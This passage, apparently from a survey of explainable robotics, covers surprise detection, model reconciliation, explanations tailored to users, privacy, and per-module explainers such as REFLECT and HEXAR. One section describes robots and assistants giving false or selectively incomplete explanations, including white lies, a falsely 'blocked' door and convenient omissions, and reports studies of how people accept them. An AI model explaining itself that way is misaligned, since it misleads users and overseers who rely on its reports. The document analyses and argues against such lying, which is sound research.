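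Participants then rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. Naming only the action scored 1.53 out of 5, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59, perhaps because the user could see the action and had set the goal. Short explanations that gave the circumstances behind the action scored highest, at 4.38. In the dishwasher example, the robot might say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm opening it before I fetch the cups," which gives its immediate intention and the one fact that explains it. Adding a later action unrelated to the surprise lowered the score to 4.06. Longer accounts of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and longer accounts of its intentions scored 3.34.

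### An algorithm for detecting surprise

A robot can't ask people to rate their surprise before every movement, so Wang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that estimates which actions will look odd. It works on a *belief-desire-intention* robot, whose program stores facts it treats as true, goals, and the plans it has committed to. For each action $a$, the robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan $(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n)$, it goes through each pair of neighbouring actions:

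1. It looks up $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$, the expected successors of the current action.
2. If the next action $a_{i+1}$ is in that set, it moves on to the next pair.
3. If $a_{i+1}$ is not in the set, it marks that action for explanation and adds it to $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$.

Suppose the user expects the robot to load the dishwasher as soon as it is open, so that $\mathcal{N}(\text{open}) = \{\text{load}\}$. The robot plans to open the dishwasher, go to the table and pick up the cups. Going to the table isn't in the set, so the robot explains it. The set becomes $\{\text{load}, \text{go to table}\}$, and next time the robot goes to the table without explaining it.

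The designer can fill the sets in advance with actions that usually go together, such as opening a door and driving through it. If the sets start out empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once, which could be tiresome at first. The robot can also keep separate sets for each user, which is a simple way to fit explanations to what each person believes.

The algorithm's loop checks only pairs of actions within a single plan, so it never checks the plan's first action. If driving to the dishwasher comes first, the algorithm misses the move that confused the user, unless the robot also compares that move with the last action of its previous plan.

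The sets also don't record the reasons for actions. Suppose the lunch robot stops after approaching a door and explains that a coat has narrowed the gap. "Stop" is now an expected action after "approach door", so if a faulty scanner makes the robot stop at a door next week, it will say nothing.

The algorithm also does not take into account how an action turns out. Grasping a box after reaching for it is normal, even if the robot then drops the box, but errors were among the situations in which the 2024 participants wanted an explanation. A robot would therefore need to detect failures separately. Wang and colleagues ran their algorithm in a simulated household but did not test with users whether it picked the right moments.

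### What people expect from a human-like robot

The robot's appearance also affects the kind of explanation people expect. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness in a standard database. Nao, a humanoid that is still plainly a machine, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Participants read about ten household actions, such as switching on a light, and wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot they had seen.

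Kopecka and Such classified an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Anthropomorphic explanations correlated weakly with human likeness ($\rho = 0.18$), and the researchers did not correct for the many correlations they tested. People referred to sensors and scanning most often for the Toyota robot. The more human-like the robot was, the less likely people were to expect "because the user asked me to" as the reason.

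The classification counts "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because it implies perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. A robot with a camera and a stored goal could give either explanation truthfully, so the high shares don't mean that most participants believed the robots had minds. Hardly anyone expected talk of feelings, which appeared in four of the 1,888 coded pieces of explanation.

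The study used only one robot at each level of human likeness, so something else may have caused the differences. Nadine was the only robot that participants described as female, and they called it eerie more often than the others. The study also covers what people expect to hear, which may differ from what they would find useful. Even so, designers of human-like robots should be careful with verbs. "I saw that you were tired" suggests much more understanding than "you hadn't moved for an hour", which may be all that the robot measured.

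### What the robot has to record

A robot needs the relevant facts at the time of the question to answer truthfully. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to those facts may make up an answer. The contents of an ethical black box suit an accident investigator, but an owner who asks what went into the salad needs a record of actions, objects, quantities and places.

A robot that answers questions about its surroundings has to record things it may not need for its task, such as whether the dishes looked rinsed. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest it might even make extra trips to check where things are. To judge its own performance, it needs to know what the user expected and how well it usually does. To answer "How did you know?", it has to store the source of each fact, whether that was a camera, an instruction or prior programming.

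The kitchen results suggest that the robot should also record the condition that triggered each action, such as the closed dishwasher or the 71 cm gap. To answer contrastive questions, it should also record the alternatives it rejected and why. It has to save all this when it decides, because someone may have moved the coat by the time the nurse asks. A robot that uses a planner can copy much of this from the planner, but an end-to-end network doesn't have one.

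The robot then has to find the right entry. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) attaches logs to the individual steps of a plan and uses a language model to pick the steps relevant to a question. On 180 questions, the model scored 0.91 on a measure that penalises both missed and irrelevant steps, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.02 for a method that matches keywords and syntax.

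A log of past events is of limited use for answering questions about a robot's abilities or about the hypothetical difficulties that participants considered most important. If nobody has ever fallen in front of the care robot, it has no record of what it does when someone falls. To answer a resident who asks about this, it needs a list of what it can do or a way to run its policy on an imagined fall.

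## How can an explanation be fitted to the person who receives it?

Even if the robot at room 12 has logged everything that led to the stop, it still has to choose which causes to tell the nurse, because listing them all would take longer than moving the coat. The causes included the coat, the widths of the door frame and the robot, the 75 cm rule and the lunch that was due in the room.

### Choosing one cause among many

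In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed over 250 social science publications to examine how people fit explanations to their listeners. He concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another, so it can leave out any cause the two would share. Suppose a coat makes a robot stop at a door it drives through on other days. The door frame is just as wide on those days, so its width can't explain why the robot stopped today, but the coat can. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, point out that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer can give a complete answer without knowing every cause.

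Several differences often remain, and people then select the unusual ones. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they cite its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch. They also favour deliberate actions. In one experiment that Miller describes, a man gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. A stop at a bar and three events outside his control had delayed him. Participants who had to undo one event overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

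Robots shouldn't copy all of these habits. A robot that favoured deliberate human actions as causes would blame the visitor who hung up the coat and not mention the 75 cm rule, even if an engineer had made the rule too cautious.

Explanations are social because people adapt them to what the listener already knows. In another experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. When they explained the assault to someone who already knew about either George's character or the circumstances of the fight, they picked a cause that the listener didn't know about. Irrelevant facts can also weaken an explanation. When people predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours, adding irrelevant details made their predictions less extreme, as if the study hours now counted for less. A nurse who hears about the coat, the battery and the lunch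 schedule may likewise pay less attention to the coat.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people explaining things to each other. Miller expects it to apply to machines too, because people attribute human-like traits to them, but that has to be tested with machines.

### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned similar ideas into an algorithm for robots that plan. A *model* here contains the current situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The robot uses its own model, $M_R$, to make a plan. The person judges that plan using $M_H$, her idea of the robot's model, which may be wrong.

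Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in its own model $M_R$, so $C(\pi^*, M_R) = C^*(M_R)$. The plan looks wrong to the person, whose model is $M_H$, if $C(\pi^*, M_H) > C^*(M_H)$, because she can think of a plan with a lower cost.

An explanation is a set $E$ of changes to $M_H$, which produce an updated model $\widehat{M}$. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is now optimal for the person too:

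$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*(\widehat{M})$$

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set $E$ of changes to the person's model that achieves this. Every change must agree with the robot's model $M_R$, so the robot can't say anything that its own model contradicts. Correcting the person's model in this way is called model reconciliation.

Suppose the lunch robot could reach room 12 in 4 steps through the day room, but it takes a 9-step route along the corridor. The nurse's model differs from the robot's in three facts:

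- The day-room door is locked, but she thinks it is open.
- The robot's battery is at 60%, but she thinks it is full.
- The service lift is out of order, but she thinks it works. A route using the lift would take 12 steps.

If the robot tells her about the battery or the lift, she will still expect the 4-step route. If it tells her that the door is locked, her model no longer includes the 4-step route, and the 9-step route becomes the shortest. The locked door is therefore the minimally complete explanation, even though she remains wrong about the battery and the lift.

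If the route using the lift took only 7 steps, the robot would have to mention the lift as well, because the nurse would otherwise expect it to go that way. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) starts the process from the question "Why plan $\pi$?", which names no alternative, so the plan has to be better than all of them. If the nurse asks only why the robot didn't go through the day room, mentioning the locked door is enough.

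To find the smallest set, the algorithm starts from $M_H$, makes one correction at a time and runs a planner to check whether $\pi^*$ has become optimal. Three differences give $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of corrections, and ten give 1,024. On four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. The share of differences the robot had to mention also varied. One or two of the ten were enough in rover-planning problems, but delivery problems required at least four of the five.

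A minimal explanation can also fail when the person later learns more about the robot. Fetch, a mobile robot, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Someone who knows none of this may wonder why it tucks its arm. "I can't move unless my arm is tucked" is a minimally complete explanation. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be low, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation is that moving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

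*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) relates the method to Miller's three properties. The explanation is contrastive because the plan has to be better than the alternatives, selective because it uses the smallest set of changes, and social because it starts from the person's model. But there can be several smallest sets, and users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

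### Do people explain plans this way?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made one teammate's map out of date.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 planned routes by marking corrections on the teammate's map. The 12 students who only had to show that each route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can give such explanations, but they didn't by default, perhaps because there were few differences and no time limit. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative.

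In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged correctly. However, no comparison group had to judge the same routes without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

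A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing the plan that the person expects. Participants asked for fewer explanations of such plans, but still asked for one about a third of the time. These plans cost 16 units on average, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, although the two averages cover different mixes of maps. The robot also can't take the expected route if the day-room door is locked.

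### Guessing what someone believes

Neither study addressed the hardest part, finding out what $M_H$ contains. The 2017 paper assumes that the robot already has the person's model in the same format as its own, and in the 2018 study the researchers wrote the faulty maps themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the model. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the robot, but a nurse who knows every fact about the building may still fail to spot the shortest route.

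Some mistakes about $M_H$ are worse than others. If the robot wrongly assumes that the nurse doesn't know about the locked door, it adds an unnecessary sentence, but if it wrongly assumes that she does, it leaves out the one fact she needs. When the robot is unsure whether someone knows a short, relevant fact, it should usually mention it.

A person's questions also reveal what they believe. A nurse who asks "Why didn't you go through the day room?" probably thinks the door is open. The 2017 paper suggests that a robot could consider several possible models of the person and narrow them down through conversation. Conversation is also needed because the nurse may be right. The algorithm changes only the person's model, so it can't correct the robot's if the nurse unlocked the door ten minutes ago.

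### What each role needs

Designers can also base explanations on people's jobs instead of their individual beliefs. This approach comes from research on *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) applied these levels to robots and software in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*. At the first level, the system shows its goals, status and actions. At the second, it explains the reasoning behind them, and at the third, it shows predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

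Sanneman and Shah developed a similar scheme for explainable AI, called SAFE-AI. It asks designers to work out what each role needs to know about a system's behaviour, its reasons and its future or alternative behaviour. Different roles need different combinations. For the robot in the doorway, they might look like this:

| Role | Perceive | Comprehend | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in charge of four robots | Robot 2 has stopped at room 12 | The gap is 71 cm and it needs 75 cm | It will call a nurse in two minutes |
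| Bystander in the corridor | An amber light shows that it has stopped | Nothing, unless they ask | It will stay still until the light turns green |
| Engineer | Scanner readings and camera images | Which reading triggered which rule | Which other doors would stop it, and what a 70 cm rule would change |

Endsley also developed a way to measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at unexpected moments and asking people what is going on. Designers can use it to check whether a display gives each role what it needs. But they can't tell from the levels which fact to show a particular person. Two nurses with the same role may need different facts, for example if only one of them knows that the day-room door is locked.

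### Designing explanations with nurses

Designers can misjudge what people in a given role need from an explanation, so Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, worked out the explanations with staff in a geriatric unit before building the robot's autonomous behaviour. Researchers drove a robot around the unit by remote control for seven days, across morning, afternoon and night shifts. The staff tried it on several tasks and chose to have it patrol the unit and raise an alarm if a patient had fallen.

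The team then listed 37 situations that might confuse nursing staff. They scored each from 0 to 5 for how likely it was and how serious the confusion would be, and used the average to set its priority. One situation, a false alarm about a patient who is actually sitting in a chair, scored 3 on both scales. The remedy was to send the nurse's phone a picture with the relevant part marked, the reason for the alarm and a colour showing the robot's confidence. The staff tested this and asked for the location to be clearer, with flashing lights on the robot and different sounds for different alarms.

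Averaging can hide rare dangers, because a situation with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 scores 3, the same as the chair. Gebellí and colleagues let teams use the higher of the two scores instead, which seems safer in a hospital.

The managers generally wanted explanations after the event, to trace incidents, while the nurses preferred a robot that performed better. Even the nurses' own predictions were unreliable. They didn't realise that most patients couldn't reach the robot to pick things up until they had tried deliveries.

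*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) describes the finished robot's seven weeks patrolling a hospital ward in Spain, where 31 nurses and nursing assistants took part. After dealing with an alarm, they could press a button for answers to two relevant questions. They did so for 12% of alarms about the robot's own failures, such as getting stuck, but for only 1% of alarms about falls, patients out of bed and closed doors. The researchers suggest that staff wanted explanations mainly when they had to fix something. Staff may also have had less to ask about the other alarms because the screen already showed what the robot had detected.

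Each week, the staff also rated their understanding of the robot and answered six multiple-choice questions about it. Both scores rose over the study. The two scores did not differ significantly before the training session, but by the last week the staff rated their understanding significantly higher than their answers justified. Asking people how well they understand a robot is therefore a poor way to estimate $M_H$.

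### Profiles that remember what people know

A robot that works with the same people for months could instead keep track of what it has told them. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built with language models. After each explanation, a model lists what the user should have learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", and the system stores each item with the date.

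The system assumes that people forget. It estimates the probability that a user still remembers an item after time $t$ as

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. With $\lambda = 0.01$ per day, for example, the probability is 93% after a week and 74% after a month.

In the version that worked best, a language model first writes a full explanation. The system then searches the user's profile for items similar to it. If it finds any, a second prompt shortens the explanation, and shortens it more if the user probably still remembers those items. If it finds none, the user gets the full explanation.

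The researchers tested this on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot. Explanations became 39% shorter when the user had heard about the topic a week earlier, and 26% shorter when it had been a month. Explanations of new topics, which users need in full, became only 3% to 4% shorter. A simpler version searched the profile using the user's question and wrote the explanation in one step. It shortened explanations of familiar topics by 35% after a week, but also shortened those of new topics by 32%, so users would have missed details they had never heard. The user's question is a poor guide to what they need to know because the same question can have different answers. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" could be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot didn't see it.

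The experiment had no real users, so it shows that the system shortens the right explanations, but not that people still understand the shortened versions. The profile also records what the robot said, which may differ from what the person understood. Given how much the hospital staff overestimated their understanding, a robot should occasionally check whether the person has understood, or at least make the full explanation easy to get.

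### Theory of mind as explainable AI

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*. A robot that estimates what a nurse believes has a limited form of this ability. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such robots by seven criteria from explainable AI: whether their explanations are concise, plausible, available for every case, faithful, stable under small changes, consistent across identical cases and efficient to produce.

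They applied the criteria to eight studies. All eight received credit for concise and plausible explanations, two for stability and consistency, and none for faithfulness.

The lack of faithfulness tests is a serious gap, but the credits mean little. A study earned the first two just by including a human evaluation, and it earned both stability and consistency by having at least 100 participants. The number of participants is not evidence that a robot gives the same explanation twice. The list also has no criterion for whether the robot has judged the person correctly. A robot could report its own reasons faithfully and still explain the wrong thing because it misjudged what the nurse knew.

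Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) question whether AI should aim for human-like social intelligence in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop volume that includes the proposal. They suggest that avoiding this goal might make people less inclined to treat machines as human. Fitting an explanation to a person doesn't require human-like social intelligence. In the day-room example, the robot only needs to keep a list of facts and note which ones the nurse probably doesn't know.

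### Telling people what they want to hear

A robot that models a person's beliefs can also predict which explanations would satisfy them. Miller's review contains advice that could be misused to favour satisfying explanations over accurate ones. He writes that if the goal is to gain people's trust, a simple explanation that they understand and accept may work better than one that is more likely to be true.

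If explanations in model reconciliation no longer have to agree with the robot's model, $M_R$, the algorithm can search for the shortest explanation that would satisfy the person, whether or not it is true. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about lies used as explanations. In their scenario, rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a roundabout route. A truthful explanation has to list all the rubble, but falsely saying that one door is blocked would explain the route just as well. Participants tended to accept the lie. About 60% approved when a person told it to a robot, but approval was weaker when the listener was human, whether a person or a robot told it. When participants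 learned that a human teammate would probably find out, the positive responses disappeared.

That last result is a good reason not to build robots that lie. People seem to approve of the lie only while it works, and it may not work for long in a building full of people. A colleague who believes a usable door is blocked could avoid it in an emergency.

Participants were much happier with a true but simplified statement that the two halves of the building weren't connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% objected to it when both teammates were human, and support was stronger when a robot gave the explanation. In the scenario, though, the explainer hadn't reasoned at this level when planning, so the statement was accurate but not faithful. It would help a rescuer but not an engineer looking for a fault in the planner.

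Chakraborti and colleagues' original rule, that every correction must agree with the robot's own model, prevents deliberate lies but not convenient omissions. For example, a robot might take the long route both because the door was locked and to avoid a resident who had complained about the robot, but mention only the door. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring the robot to always disclose certain facts, such as safety problems and its own errors, and by letting people ask for the full explanation. Tailoring should change the amount of detail and the wording, while the recorded reasons stay the same for everyone.

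### The privacy cost of a profile

To fit explanations to individuals over time, a robot has to recognise them and remember what they know. Gebellí and colleagues leave recognition to a separate system, which they assume protects privacy. Such protection can't be taken for granted. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reviewed the written instructions that researchers give to language models in robots. Only 20% mentioned privacy, although several of the systems stored conversations or kept lasting user profiles. Some systems may have protected the data elsewhere in their software.

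The hospital robot protected patients' privacy more carefully. It sent pictures to staff phones only during an alarm and never stored them, and it didn't process medical information. But staff had to log in at the start of each shift, and the system recorded who dealt with each alarm and whether they asked for an explanation. This is reasonable in a research study with written consent, but in an ordinary workplace a manager could use the same data to see which nurses respond slowly or keep asking basic questions, and nurses who know this may stop asking.

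A robot can provide much of the benefit of a tailored explanation without keeping a profile of the person. It can infer a lot from the person's role and from the question itself, and delete both once it has answered. A profile is more useful for people who see the same robot every day and are tired of hearing the same explanation. They could keep the profile on their own phones, where they can read, correct and delete it.

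## How does a robot built from separate modules produce an explanation?

The system has to identify why the lunch robot stopped before it can fit the explanation to the nurse. This is easier in a modular robot, because people can read the information its modules pass to each other. But a task planner chooses a sequence of actions, a motion planner chooses a path and an object detector assigns a label, so researchers have developed a different explanation method for each.

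### Planning it the other way

*Explainable Planning* (2017) warned against answering "why did you do that?" with "because it got me closer to the goal", since that is true of nearly every step in a plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues instead make the planner produce a plan that does what the person expected, then compare it with the original.

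In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to bring pallet 1 to shelf 6 and take pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.0 minutes. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user asks why it doesn't load pallet 2. The program answers in four steps:

1. It turns the question into a constraint by adding a new fact to the goal, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true.
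2. The same planner solves the altered problem.
3. The program checks that the new plan also works in the original model.
4. It displays both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.

The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom has to return to shelf 6 for the pallet, and Jerry can't bring pallet 1 there until Tom is out of the way. The program displays the extra 3.5 minutes, but users have to work out from the timetable that Tom is blocking Jerry.

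Unlike model reconciliation, this method doesn't require the robot to know what the person believes. However, the resulting plan can fit the wording of a question but miss its point. When the question was why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a 23.0-minute plan in which Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. Requiring the action to contribute to a goal produced a 29.0-minute plan, which is a fairer test of the user's idea.

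A constraint can only remove options. If $M_R$ is the robot's model and $M_R^{\phi}$ is the same model with the user's constraint $\phi$, the lowest possible costs satisfy

$$C^*(M_R^{\phi}) \ge C^*(M_R)$$

A question would therefore never lead a perfect planner to a better plan. Real planners often produce plans that are good but not the best possible. In tests with randomly generated questions, some constraints led to better plans than the original, which means the robot should have done what the question suggested. One constraint reduced a plan's cost from 256 to 171.

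The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. For the other questions, the constraint usually added little to the planning time, with a median of under four seconds on every problem. A timeout doesn't prove that the user's idea is impossible, so the robot can say only that it found no way to do it.

If a task is impossible, an ordinary planner returns nothing that explains why. *Task planning and explanation with virtual actions* (2022) gives the planner imaginary actions that each make one missing fact true. If the resulting plan includes an imaginary "open the door" action, the robot has no means of opening doors. In another example, the robot can open the door with a key card, but the card is locked inside the room. The method then returns a loop in which the robot needs the card to open the door and must open the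 door to get the card.

Krarup and colleagues also asked 15 people what they wanted to know about plans, and 157 of their 168 questions were "why" questions. In the household dataset of Wachowiak and colleagues, the share was only about 10%. Krarup's participants already knew how the planning model worked and could see what the robots did, so they had less need to ask about facts. The method probably suits a warehouse supervisor better than someone who has just bought a household robot.

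### Finding what blocks a path

A motion planner rejects any path that breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. To find out why the planner rejected the path a person expected, a program can change one obstacle or setting at a time and plan again.

Suppose the lunch robot is 55 cm wide and its motion planner keeps 10 cm free on each side, so it needs a gap of 75 cm. The doorway is 90 cm wide without the coat.

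| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the coat from the map | The gap is 90 cm and the robot drives in |
| Reduce the margin from 10 cm to 8 cm | The robot needs 71 cm and just fits |
| Double the time allowed for planning | The robot still finds no path |

The coat and the margin are both correct answers. The nurse can move the coat, while an engineer might ask whether the margin is too cautious. The third test matters because many motion planners try random movements until they find a path or run out of time. If doubling the time had produced a path, the time limit would have caused the failure.

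Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) developed a method for explaining motion planners in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*. According to Love and colleagues, this method uses templates and draws on the planner's constraints and parameters.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. Its four-legged robot guides blind people. The model receives a list of detected objects with their distances and positions and, in some versions, the planned path. It replies in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right."

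This sounds like a reason, but nothing in the system checks whether the chair caused the turn. If the corridor bends right at that point, the robot would have turned anyway. Removing the chair from the planner's map and planning again would show whether the chair made a difference, but a person walking behind the robot may not have time to wait for the result.

### Which inputs mattered

Some modules make a single prediction, such as an object label or a recommendation. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a widely used method for explaining predictions. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the module's output for each and fits a simple model to the results.

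Love and colleagues use LIME for a robot skill that recommends a pizza based on the ingredients in the kitchen. Let $x$ be the real list of ingredients and $z$ an altered list, where $z_i = 1$ if ingredient $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The module gives the recommended pizza a probability $f(z)$. LIME approximates this with a weighted sum,

$$g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

and chooses the weights that minimise

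$$\sum_z k(x,z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $k(x,z)$ is larger for lists that are more like the real one. The simple model therefore only has to be accurate near this particular kitchen.

Suppose the module gives a pizza a probability of 0.90. Without mushrooms the probability falls to 0.20, and without olives it falls to 0.85. If the ingredients act independently, their weights are 0.70 and 0.05. The robot can then say that it chose the pizza mainly because of the mushrooms.

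A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "either ham or mushrooms will do". If both are in the kitchen, removing one changes nothing, so LIME may give each a modest weight and hide the rule. LIME also has the same weakness as greying out image patches, because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the module's training data. The pizza recommender didn't really need LIME, since it is a decision tree. Love and colleagues used a different method for each module to show that their system could combine them.

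### What would have made it work

When a robot drops something or fails to stack it, people usually want to know what it should have done differently. A *causal model* represents which variables affect which others, so it can predict what would happen if the robot changed one of them.

*Why did I fail?* (2022) uses such a model to explain why a robot failed to stack one cube on another. The variables include the cube's offset in two horizontal directions and the height from which the robot drops it. The method divides each variable into intervals and, starting from the failed attempt, searches for the nearest combination of intervals with a predicted chance of success above 80%. In one example, the cube was off-centre in one direction and the predicted chance of success was zero. Shifting the cube by one interval raised the predicted chance to 85%, so the explanation for the failure was the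 offset in that direction.

A failure can have more than one nearest solution. In a second example, changing either the drop height or one horizontal offset by a single interval would have worked, and the answer depended on which variable the search tried first. A designer should therefore have the search start with the variables that the listener can change. The method can attribute a failure only to variables in its model. If the cube slid off because its surface was greasy and the model has no variable for grease, the search may still attribute the failure to an offset.

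### Asking a language model about the log

Building a causal model for every skill takes work, but most robots already produce logs. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework whose modules exchange messages in standard formats. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) cites an estimate that 55% of commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. A language model that can answer questions from ROS logs could therefore work on many different robots.

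A long log may not fit into a language model's input, however, and most of it is irrelevant to the question. *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program looks up relevant text and the language model writes an answer from it. A database represents each log entry as a list of numbers, and entries with similar meanings have similar lists. The program converts the user's question into a list in the same way and retrieves the entries whose lists are closest to it.

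The system was tried in a navigation test from a European robotics competition, and technical users rated its explanations. A good rating doesn't show that an explanation was correct, and the test covered only navigation.

The cause of a failure may also have little in common with the question, as when a user asks "Why didn't you bring my coffee?" and the relevant entry is about a charging cable. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics*, a method that matched questions to plan steps by similarity scored 0.62, compared with 0.91 for a language model that chose the steps.

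Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, summarise the robot's experience before asking about it. Their system, also called REFLECT, works at three levels:

- The lowest level turns camera images, depth readings and sound into a list of objects, their states, their positions and any noises.
- The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, such as a new noise or an object that moved.
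- The top level keeps only what the robot observed at the end of each sub-task.

A language model checks in order whether each sub-task succeeded. In one example, a robot has to boil water. It picks up a pot, fills it and moves toward the stove, but when it tries to put the pot on the burner at 0:44, its gripper is empty. The model reads the middle level up to that point, finds the sound of something dropping at 0:36 and explains that the robot dropped the pot on the way. If every sub-task had succeeded but the water was still cold, the model would have looked for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

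With GPT-4 as the language model, REFLECT correctly explained 86 of 100 failures in simulation, where it had perfect information about the objects. On a real arm in a toy kitchen, it correctly explained 22 of 30. For the 16 failures on the real arm that occurred while carrying out a plan, it explained 11 with sound and 8 without. This reliance on sound limits which robots can use it. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) had to test REFLECT without sound because its robot had no microphone.

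REFLECT's explanations also helped a language model plan repairs. Its plans fixed the problem in 80 of the 100 simulated cases when it had the explanation, and in 50 when it didn't. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because a wrong explanation would usually have led to a wrong repair.

An explanation can miss the cause of a failure if the summary omits a relevant detail. When Liu and colleagues had a language model write the summary instead, the system explained only 6 of the 16 real execution failures. In one case, a robot failed to take an egg from a closed fridge. The summary included the attempt and the empty gripper but not the closed door, so the explanation left out the cause.

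### One explainer per module

HEXAR, by Love and colleagues, combines several of these methods on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each of the robot's five modules has its own explainer:

- *Task planner:* a language model that sees the instruction, the plan and whether each skill succeeded
- *Navigation:* a language model that reads a filtered navigation log and a list of example problems
- *Asking a person for help:* a causal model that finds what would have led to success
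- *Speech:* a fixed sentence for when a speech runs out of time
- *Pizza recommender:* LIME

A selector chooses which explainer answers. If a skill failed or the plan was invalid, it picks the explainer for that module. Otherwise, a language model picks one based on the user's question.

The researchers tested HEXAR in a studio apartment using 20 scenarios, most of them failures they caused deliberately by putting obstacles in the robot's way, changing its settings or giving it faulty plans. Each scenario had three versions of the task and three questions, ranging from "What happened?" to questions about a specific problem, so each method produced 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that was given all the logs, and with a system that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge their answers. Every language model in the test was Phi-4, which is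 small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

| | HEXAR | One model reading all logs | All explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included incorrect facts | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Found the cause with no incorrect facts | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The version that combined all the explainers found the cause nearly as often as HEXAR did but added far more false information. In one scenario, a user asked for coffee in the living room, but the robot was on its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR picked the navigation explainer and gave the charger as the reason. The combined version also mentioned the charger, but it falsely claimed that the plan was wrong because it skipped the trip to the kitchen.

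Love and colleagues trace most of the combined version's errors to the planner's explainer, which tended to report faults that the plan didn't have. In the coffee case, its input contained only a failed task, a plan and the user's request for a reason, with no mention of the charger, so it made up a reason from that material. A language model can also reply that it doesn't have enough information, as the navigation explainer did in the only one of the 180 cases where HEXAR picked the wrong explainer. The robot had a faulty plan to deliver a book, and the reply was unhelpful but didn't mislead the user.

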